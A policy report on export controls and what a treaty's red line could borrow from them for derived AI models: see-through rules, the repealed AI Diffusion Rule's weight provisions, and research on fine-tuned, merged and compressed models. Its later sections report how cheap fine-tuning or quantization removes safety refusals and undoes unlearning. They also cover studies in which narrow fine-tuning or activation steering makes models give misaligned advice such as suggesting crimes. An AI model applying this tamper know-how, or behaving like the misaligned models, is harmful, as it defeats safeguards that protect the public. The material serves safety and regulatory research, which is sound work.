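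BIS defers to other governments in one case. It removes the threshold for a type of lithography equipment used to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list. Under this provision, a manufacturer in such a country answers only to its own authorities.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the equipment cases in the table's last row as changes made to match the two direct product rules for chipmaking equipment that BIS issued at the same time.

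### Covered chips in foreign data centres

In November 2026 BIS removed the threshold for another purpose. Its new section 744.24 concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that from 2009 until then, BIS held that providing cloud computing power was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on the same kind of chip in another country.

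Under the new control, a supplier needs a licence to ship covered chips or computers if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide this much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, and provides for case-by-case review of licence applications.

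Morrison Foerster describes the control as "effectively" a see-through provision. It applies to covered US-origin items even when they are part of a foreign-made product, and a reseller who knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the de minimis thresholds.

The ordinary calculation shows why BIS needed this. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds servers around American AI chips and sells them to a data centre in Germany. The chips may account for most of the price, but if they need no licence for Germany, they do not count as controlled content, and the controlled share is zero. The result would be the same if the data centre had Chinese customers, because the calculation excludes end-use and end-user rules such as section 744.24. The direct product rule for advanced computing might still cover the servers, but the content test alone would not.

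The control also continues after delivery. If the German data centre initially serves only European customers and later rents capacity above the limit to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence, even if the holder of the chips at that point had no part in the original sale. BIS follows a component through incorporation, resale and changes of purpose, but limits the burden with conditions on knowledge, computing power and customers. Model developers could face similar rules if an agreement applied regardless of how much of a new model came from a dangerous one, but only above a certain level of capability. However, an inspector can find a chip inside a server because it remains a separate object, whereas two models that have been averaged together no longer exist as separate objects within the result.

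### The QRS11 and Boeing's aircraft

The best-known dispute over a see-through rule began with the QRS11, a gyroscope on a chip about an inch across that measures how fast something is turning. The Maverick missile's guidance system used it, and in 1993 the State Department determined that it had significant military utility. This determination kept the chip under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items, which are separate from the EAR and have no de minimis threshold.

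The sensor was also used in civil aircraft, in a Thales Avionics standby instrument fitted to several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer types, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*. Under the State Department's reading of its rules, an airliner with this instrument needed the same kind of licence as the sensor.

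Boeing disagreed because it believed its aircraft came under the EAR and needed no licence, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006). The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) reports that the company shipped 94 jets with the sensor abroad between 2000 and 2003, including 19 to China, to which US law specifically bars defence exports. Boeing continued after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers had advised that the department had no jurisdiction.

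In autumn 2003, Boeing could deliver two 737s to China only after President George W. Bush signed a last-minute waiver. In 2006 it paid $15 million to settle the case, then the largest fine on any company under the Arms Export Control Act, and accepted outside supervision of its export compliance. Penalties for Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 totaled $22 million. Part of Boeing's fine was for ignoring the department's orders and, according to the charges, for making false statements, so the see-through rule accounts for only some of the $15 million.

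The sensor sold for less than $2,000 and a jet for about $60 million, so the sensor made up around 0.003% of the price. Boeing executives argued that an enemy who wanted the sensor could get it more easily than by buying an airliner and taking it apart. Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* criticised the licence requirement as absurd and called the sensor perhaps the "poster child" for the unwanted spread of military controls.

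The opposing case is reasonable, because the sensor would work just as well in a missile once removed from an aircraft, and a price threshold would never catch a part this cheap. But Boeing's point about the buyer seems stronger for a new airliner, since the danger came from the sensor on its own and buying an aircraft was an implausible way to get one.

The government eventually adopted much the same view without giving up jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) moved specified sensors to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction if they were built into a standby instrument or exported solely to be built into one. Sensors sent to a foreign instrument maker needed a licence for every country except Canada. The finished instruments and aircraft faced only anti-terrorism controls, but they remained subject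 to the EAR regardless of their share of US content.

After manufacturers asked about other uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) extended this treatment to primary instruments and automatic flight controls, again with no threshold. By April 2026, the QRS11 was no longer on the list of zero-threshold cases.

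BIS kept authority over any aircraft with the sensor but stopped treating the aircraft like a missile part. The same approach would work for models that contain a trace of a prohibited model only if regulators could tell when the dangerous capability was no longer usable.

### Designing American parts out

Foreign manufacturers could avoid see-through rules more simply by not buying American parts. BIS acknowledged in its 2008 rule that a heavier compliance burden gives companies more reason to buy elsewhere, and that clearer rules might reduce the pressure to "design out" American items. According to Mondaq, Commerce Secretary Gary Locke quoted the head of a European aerospace group who saw no solution except to leave American technology out of European products altogether. Duane Morris (2009) reported that BIS asked companies that year how export controls affected their decisions to use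 American parts.

After the United States moved commercial satellites under the ITAR in 1999, China could not launch a satellite with ITAR-controlled parts without American permission. To avoid this requirement, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space developed communications satellites that it marketed as "ITAR-free", and China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. Avoiding every controlled part proved difficult, even though the company had a strong commercial reason to do so. In 2013 Thales Alenia acknowledged that the label had been wrong and blamed its American suppliers.

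Much of this evidence comes from companies that wanted looser rules, and it does not show how many sales American suppliers lost. But BIS had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and the government later narrowed its controls. vLex's *Proposed Itar Rule To Relax Itar Licensing For Components* describes a March 2011 State Department proposal to ease licensing for military components inside commercial products. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce list. The resulting compromise for most military and spacecraft items on that list is a threshold of zero for arms-embargoed countries and 25% elsewhere, according to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015).

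If a red line led developers to design out a prohibited model, that would be partly a success. The United States wanted foreign companies to keep buying its sensors and satellite parts, while the parties to an agreement on dangerous AI would want developers to stop building on a prohibited model. A prohibition is harder to apply when thousands of developers have already used the model. Airlines were flying with the QRS11 before most of them had reason to think about missile controls, and developers whose products descend from a newly prohibited model would be in a similar position. They could choose a different base for their next product, but removing the prohibited model from a finished one might mean retraining from scratch.

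## What did the US rule on AI model weights say about modified models?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last full week of the Biden administration, was the only US export rule that expressly covered modified models. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Most of its 41 pages concern chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the rule's controls on models the first of their kind.

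The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the control list for the unpublished weights of any AI model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Sending these weights to any other country required a licence, though an exception covered most recipients based in the United States and 18 partners, such as Germany and Japan. BIS would by default refuse licences for recipients headquartered anywhere else. The rule did not restrict access over the internet, so a Brazilian company could use a covered model on its American developer's computers but could not easily get a copy of the weights.

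BIS used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world, and government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

### Counting the operations

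A technical note defined "operations" as those used in pre-training and any later training, including fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and curating data. This settled a point that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had left unclear. BIS illustrated the count with a simple network of N weights. Processing one training example takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D examples, the total is:

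Training operations = 6 × N × D

In a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By this formula, training takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the threshold. If a customer then fine-tunes the model on 2 trillion more tokens, the total rises to 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the rule covers the fine-tuned version even though it did not cover the original.

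Fine-tuning could bring a model under the control but could not remove it, because a model's total training compute can only rise. If a developer retrained a covered model until it had lost all its knowledge of dangerous chemistry, the safer version would have a higher total than the original. Export control officials can allow for this when they decide on a licence. If a red line defined prohibited models by total training compute, developers could not comply by making a model safer.

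The count could also include computation spent on a different model. A second technical note applied when more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, as often happens in distillation. The table shows what then counted towards the student model's total.

| Teacher's weights | Teacher's answers | Operations counted for the student |
|---|---|---|
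| Unpublished | Unpublished | Its own training, generating the answers, and the teacher's training |
| Published | Unpublished | Its own training and generating the answers |
| Either | Published | Its own training only |

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls the gap left without such a provision the "distillation loophole". If the computation used to train the teacher doesn't count, a developer can train a capable student with little computation and stay below the threshold. The paper argues that accounting recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allow this.

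BIS treated fine-tuned variants of a teacher, and copies saved at different stages of training, as one model, so a developer could not stay under 10% by dividing the work among near-identical teachers. If several unpublished models supplied the data, only the one with the most training operations counted. BIS also ruled out double counting. In its example, model A helps to train models B and C, which then help to train model D. A's operations count once towards D's total, so computation could carry over through more than one generation.

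The 10% condition still left a large gap. A developer can pre-train a model on ordinary text and then fine-tune it briefly on a closed model's answers, and the fine-tuning might account for less than 1% of all the operations. DeepSeek's $10,000 fine-tuning of V3 on R1's reasoning was probably on this scale, although R1's training would not have counted anyway because its weights were published. Developers of closed models also rarely disclose how much computation they used, so a student model's developer might have been unable to work out the total.

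### Models built on published weights

BIS did not control published weights, and it wanted people to be able to adapt them. A note to the entry therefore exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. In the preamble, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, apparently by mistake.

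Suppose the reference figure was 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A quarter of that is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the higher fixed limit of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> applied. A company could download a published model, train it further with up to that many operations and keep the resulting weights secret without needing a licence under 4E091. If better published models raised the reference figure to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the allowance would grow to 10<sup>26</sup>.

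Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a closed model derived from an open one as subject to control once it exceeds the allowance. Under the entry's wording, however, exceeding the allowance only removed the exemption. To be controlled, the model's total training compute, including the compute used to train the original, still had to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

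BIS used the same reference figure to exempt closed models that had taken fewer operations to train, reasoning that no one would have reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. The threshold could therefore rise as published models improved, and a closed model could stop being controlled because a competitor had published a better one. That makes sense for an export control, which has little effect once everyone has the technology. It would be strange in a red line, because a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is still unacceptable after someone publishes another that can.

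### The chips as the ancestor

BIS added a direct product rule, section 734.9(l), to cover model weights produced abroad. The rule in effect treated a data centre as a plant and the model as its product. It applied to a 4E091 model bound for any destination if a plant outside the United States, or a major component of one, had produced it. The plant or component had to be subject to the EAR and fall under one of the listed entries for advanced chips, computers and related equipment.

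Section 734.9(l) left out the usual first route to jurisdiction, which covers items produced directly with specified technology or software. 4E091 classed weights as technology, so if BIS had included that route and listed 4E091 as a qualifying input, it could have argued that a model made with the help of a covered model was the covered model's direct product. Under the text BIS adopted, jurisdiction depended on the chips used for training, regardless of the parent model.

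Under a note to the paragraph, a covered foreign item "includes any foreign produced item that is further trained or modified" through fine-tuning, quantization "or other techniques". Taken alone, these words could cover every fine-tuned foreign model, however small. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the note more narrowly in the preamble, saying that if a foreign developer had trained a covered model on controlled chips, further training on other hardware would not affect whether it was subject to the EAR. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also interprets the note as preserving a model's existing status. Without the note, a developer could have done the last few hours of training on uncontrolled chips and argued that those chips had produced the final weights.

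The rule does not mention merging, though "other techniques" might include it. Suppose someone averages two models that each took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The merged model would exceed the threshold if both models' training counted, but the technical notes do not make clear whether it does.

BIS also set rules for data-centre operators and cloud companies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, includes the guidelines for operators with BIS approval to receive large numbers of chips. These operators could not train a covered model outside the favoured countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one there if this took no more than 25% of the original model's training operations. A cloud company training a covered model for a customer headquartered outside those countries had to treat this as a red flag and ask whether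 the customer meant to export the weights. A cloud company knows how much computation its customer is using, but it may not know which model the customer started from or where the training data came from.

### Three models under the rule

Suppose a French company trains a covered model in France on Nvidia chips and sends the weights to a Japanese company under the licence exception. The Japanese company fine-tunes the model on chips outside US jurisdiction. The fine-tuned model remains subject to the EAR because of the note on further training. Sending it to an Indian company would require a US licence, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

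If the original model were American and trained in the United States, section 734.9(l) would fit less well, because the model would not have been produced on controlled chips outside the country. The general rules on US-origin technology, and on foreign technology drawn from it, would apply instead. BIS did not explain whether a fine-tuned model was still the American original or a new foreign technology. The rules would usually cover it either way, because the original's share of its value would be well above the content threshold.

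Suppose an Indian company trains a model from scratch, without using any American model, in its own data centre and on its own data. If it uses Nvidia chips and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the chips make the model's weights subject to the EAR. The company would need a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Indonesia, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. Section 734.9(l) would not have applied if the company had trained an identical model on chips outside US jurisdiction. This difference is hard to defend in a red line on dangerous capabilities, because the two models can do exactly the same things.

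A small distilled model can be covered because the operations used to train its teacher count toward its total. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a student model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of unpublished answers from a closed American model with 1 trillion weights. The student's own training takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about one two-thousandth of the threshold, and generating the answers takes roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the teacher took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the student's total is about 2.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so it counts as a 4E091 model.

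If the Singaporean company used controlled chips, the student would also be subject to the EAR under section 734.9(l). If it used other chips, BIS would have to argue that the student drew on US technology, even though the teacher's weights never left the United States. If the teacher's weights were published, the student's total would be about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, far below the threshold.

The teacher's computation therefore helped determine whether the student was on the control list, while the chips determined whether section 734.9(l) gave the United States jurisdiction over it. The counting rule is the closer precedent for a red line, because it made one model's status depend on the model that taught it. But the rule counted the teacher's computation regardless of what the student had learned, so a student trained only to translate recipes would have as much added to its total as one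 trained to design pathogens.

### Reasons and objections

BIS justified the control on model weights mainly by how easily weights spread. Developers build safeguards around their models, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do. BIS argued that these risks applied equally to models trained abroad with US technology.

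Chips were a practical basis for jurisdiction because BIS believed that nobody could train a model at this scale without advanced ones, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. That basis would work only as long as the United States kept its position in the chip supply chain. The same reasons apply to any sufficiently powerful model, whatever its origin, which may be why BIS relied so little on whether a model was derived from another.

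The official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 public comments. Much of the public criticism concerned chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and similar companies opposed the rule when it was announced. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that several prominent American technology firms complained that it held back US businesses without addressing the security concerns. The rule also had supporters, including an advocacy group that called the framework "an important step forward" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*.

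*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the weights control itself. It puts the threshold at roughly double the training computation of the most advanced models of the time and argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". The threshold objection is weaker than it sounds because BIS meant to cover only the next generation of models and expected developers to keep increasing the computation they used.

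The exemption for published weights is harder to defend as a security measure. A company would have needed a licence to send covered weights to one customer in Brazil, but none to post them online for everyone. BIS accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now. It cited safety research by small independent groups and translation tools that small companies had built on open models. It also knew of no open model above the threshold, so the exemption had not yet excluded anything that 4E091 would otherwise have covered.

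### Repeal and the rules that remain

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty during that time about whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid.

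The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it had never enforced the rule, so a treaty could borrow the wording on fine-tuning and synthetic data, but there is no evidence of how those provisions work in practice. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips. US jurisdiction can therefore still extend to chips made abroad with American technology, but no longer to models because they were trained on those chips. Copies of the EAR saved before that date, including the April 2026 text, still contain the weights provisions and can make them appear to be in force.

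The control list now has no entry specific to model weights, so the general rules apply. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the unpublished weights of an American model would normally be EAR99, the category for unlisted items, unless another entry covered them. They could be exported to most countries without a licence, but would need one to go to Cuba, to many companies on the Entity List or to a project to build weapons of mass destruction. Published weights are outside the EAR.

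Even this assumes that weights count as technology or software under the regulations, because other information is not subject to the EAR. BIS described AI models as software programs in the 2025 preamble but listed their weights as technology. Now that the entry is gone, the classification is less clear.

The change is substantial for models made abroad. If a German company fine-tunes a closed American model whose weights are EAR99, those weights do not count as controlled content for a shipment to India, because they would need no licence to go there. The fine-tuned model is therefore outside US jurisdiction, unless it contains other controlled technology. For a shipment to Cuba, the weights do count, and the 10% threshold applies. The use of Nvidia chips would no longer make the Indian model trained from scratch, or the Singaporean student model, subject to the EAR.

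BIS now relies mainly on controlling computing power. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, and in November 2026 it added the control on foreign data centres with Chinese customers. These controls can stop a company from training a model, but they do little to restrict a finished model that someone can fine-tune on a few chips.

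## What passes from a model into its fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions?

Fine-tuning, merging and compression, unlike distillation, all start from a copy of an existing model's weights, so there would be something in the result for a content test to measure. But the test would be useful only if regulators could agree on how to measure the original's share, and if that share were related to what the red line prohibits.

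### The arithmetic of a derived model

Most of a language model's weights belong to large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices, fine-tuning replaces it with:

W′ = W + ΔW

Here ΔW is the change, with one entry for each weight. In full fine-tuning, training can alter every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The developer leaves W alone and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the change:

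W′ = W + BA

In an example from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank, the narrow dimension of B and A, is 8. W then has 16,777,216 weights, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the original low-rank adaptation paper reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than in full fine-tuning.

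B and A together form an adapter. The developer can distribute the adapter as a small separate file, or add BA to W and publish only the sum. Apart from rounding, the model gives the same answers either way.

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models of the same design:

W<sub>merged</sub> = (1 − λ) × W<sub>1</sub> + λ × W<sub>2</sub>

The mixing weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two models contribute equally. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes a more flexible method. Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights leaves a "task vector", τ, which represents what the fine-tuning changed. Anyone can then add a multiple of τ to another model of the same design, or subtract it to weaken the behaviour that the fine-tuning taught. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers have used subtraction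 to remove toxic language and stereotyping. The arithmetic is the same when the fine-tuning taught a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Quantization and pruning make lossy copies. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantization rounds each original weight to the nearest one. Pruning zeroes the weights that seem to matter least.

### Measuring the original's share

A content test for models could count the unchanged weights, measure the size of the change, or compare training computation or market value. These methods give very different results for a single low-rank fine-tune.

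Suppose a company downloads a free model with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. The model has 32 layers, each with four matrices of the size above, and the company adds a rank-8 adapter to all 128 of them, which comes to about 8.4 million numbers. The company trains the adapter on 4,100 examples of 500 tokens each and sells the resulting model for $20,000. Suppose also that the typical change to an adapted weight is 1% of that weight's size.

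| Measure | Calculation | Original's share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights, adapter in a separate file | 6.9 billion of 6.908 billion numbers | 99.9% |
| Unchanged weights, adapter added in | 4.75 billion of 6.9 billion weights | 69% |
| Size of the change, across the whole model | 100% minus about 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Training computation | 550 billion of 550.002 billion tokens | More than 99.999% |
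| Market value | $0 of $20,000 | 0% |

The first two rows describe the same model in two file formats. Merging the adapter into the original can change all 2.1 billion weights in the matrices it applies to, so the company could cut the original's share by almost a third without changing what the model does. The market-value result is just as artificial because it depends on the original being free. Measured by production cost, the original's share would again be close to 100%.

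Counting changed weights also gives odd results for full fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after different kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed 85% to 94% of the weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, usually changed 5% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, kept 86% of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. By this measure, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning would contain far more of its original than one that learned only a company's house style through supervised fine-tuning.

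The count of unchanged weights also depends on how "unchanged" is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In one experiment, they trained a model in two slightly different ways, and 94% of the weights in the two results matched at that tolerance, while all of them matched at 0.0001.

Counting unchanged weights works worst for quantized models. Rounding alters nearly every weight, so a compressed copy could appear to contain almost nothing of the original even though it behaves almost identically. The size of the change is a better measure here, because rounding moves each weight only slightly. Training computation is probably the easiest measure to document. By either of these last two measures, though, an ordinary fine-tuned model is almost entirely the original, so the share of original content would be a poor guide to whether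 its behaviour had changed.

### Safeguards are easy to lose

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. Further training can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 models with published weights, five of which had extra defences against tampering. The largest had about 8 billion parameters. The study applied nine kinds of modification, tried many settings for each, and scored the resulting models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. It counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

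Every model, including those with extra defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one modification. The researchers were looking for the worst case, so these scores do not describe a typical fine-tune. But the worst case is the relevant one for a red line, which has to deal with people trying to get round it.

The work involved is small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent testers have broken even the most resistant methods within several hundred training steps, and many methods within dozens. According to the paper, thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training data could be harder.

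Safeguards can also disappear by accident. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), even generic disturbances to a model's weights, such as rounding errors, may weaken its safety behaviour. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which quantization removed safeguards while a standard measure of language quality remained good. A company that compressed a compliant model to fit on a laptop might therefore have no sign that the result no longer complied.

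Compression can also restore safeguards. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the rounding to repair safety training damaged by fine-tuning. This took less than 40 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights on one consumer graphics card. A derived model can therefore be safer or more dangerous than its parent even when the two have nearly the same content.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Some developers use unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of only training the model to withhold it. Unlearning often hides the knowledge without erasing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

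Quantization can have the same effect. Developers want unlearning to leave a model's other abilities intact, so they change the weights as little as possible, and quantization can round these small changes away. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) identified this problem and found that larger changes to the weights could help, at some risk to the model's general performance. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites experiments in which quantization restored up to 83% of the supposedly removed information.

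Later results are more mixed. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) tested a method that makes larger changes. Rounding to 4 bits had a marginal effect on one model and none on a second, and it made a third forget slightly more. *KUDA* (2026) reports unlearning that survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Compression therefore does not always bring knowledge back, but a regulator could not assume that unlearning survives compression.

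A model that never learned dangerous material seems harder to make dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered out text on potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific papers.

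The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the dangerous knowledge, more than ten times as many as models whose safeguards had been added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, but it quickly defeated one of the safeguards added after training. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

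Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much filtering achieved. They retested the same models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, although neither model's behaviour at release had changed. They conclude that lacking information at release does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to acquire a capability. Both studies measured answers to multiple-choice biology questions, which is far from measuring the ability to make a weapon.

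For a derived-item rule, it would help to know whether the original model lacked a capability or only had it suppressed. If the capability was suppressed, derived models contain the same hidden knowledge, and a later developer may unintentionally restore the capability. If the original never had it, derived models have less to inherit, though Rosati and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this too heavily.

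### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers, each set in a single field such as health advice, car maintenance or computer code. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. A model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models fine-tuned on correct answers in the same fields did not show this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

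Wang and colleagues attribute the bad behaviour to malicious characters, which are among the many a model learns from its original training text. Bad advice is easier to produce in the voice of a malicious character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model then uses it to answer other questions too. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that seemed to correspond to such characters, and could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting those patterns.

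Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four models with public weights. Adjusting a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Because this kind of adjustment changes a running model's behavior but not its weights, the misbehaving model would count as 100% original under a content test.

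Very small changes to the weights can also be enough. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a model with 14 billion weights using a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Such an adapter has thousands of numbers, roughly a millionth as many as the model.

The effect is often just as easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost completely restored the behaviour of a model misaligned by insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. As many examples of correct health advice worked nearly as well. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 sets of examples by combining three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more readily between subjects than between tasks, but good examples from almost any of the 12 sets removed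 most of it.

These findings may not apply to fine-tuning in general. Rao and colleagues found that both misalignment and recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the examples, and that rapid recovery mostly disappeared when the good and bad answers were of similar length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training earlier prevented it while preserving more than 90% of the performance on the intended task. That study found a stronger effect in larger models, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size.

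*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also measured eight kinds of behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks shifted least. On the study's scale, they shifted by at most 0.176 in any model, while the shift in sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, reached 0.438. Emergent misalignment therefore looks like a larger problem for red lines on deception or harmful advice than for those on weapons. It mostly changes what a model is inclined to do, and there is little sign that it gives the model new technical knowledge.

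### What survives a merge

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) shows that the mixing weight in a merge predicts behaviour poorly, even though it resembles a content share. Zhou and Rodolà used adapters that made Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B give bad medical or financial advice and misbehave more broadly. They merged each medical adapter with either the financial adapter for the same model or a harmless one, then measured how much of the broad misbehaviour remained.

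| Share of the partner adapter | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 0% |

When the medical adapter is merged in equal parts with another adapter, either nearly all of the broad misbehaviour survives or almost none does, depending on whether the other adapter has the same trait.

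The narrow harm from the original training usually outlasted the broad misbehaviour. When a harmless adapter made up 40% of the Qwen mixture, 10% of the broad misbehaviour remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. An inspector who asked only general questions could conclude that the merge had fixed the model when it still gave dangerous medical advice. However, in one test without the researchers' usual adjustment for adapter size, a 10% share of a strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm.

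Zhou and Rodolà also deleted parts of the misaligned adapters' changes, as pruning would. Keeping the largest quarter of the changes in Qwen preserved 74% of the broad misbehaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. Equal amounts of content can therefore preserve very different amounts of a behaviour.

Merging did not create every ability that joint training could. A separate experiment used adapters that read another model's internal activity. An adapter trained on two tasks together found 23.7% of the secret words the other model was concealing. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks found at most 9.5%, and merges of those adapters found at most 12.6%. This is mildly reassuring about merges of individually harmless models, but it concerns one unusual skill, and all the experiments merged adapters, not complete models.

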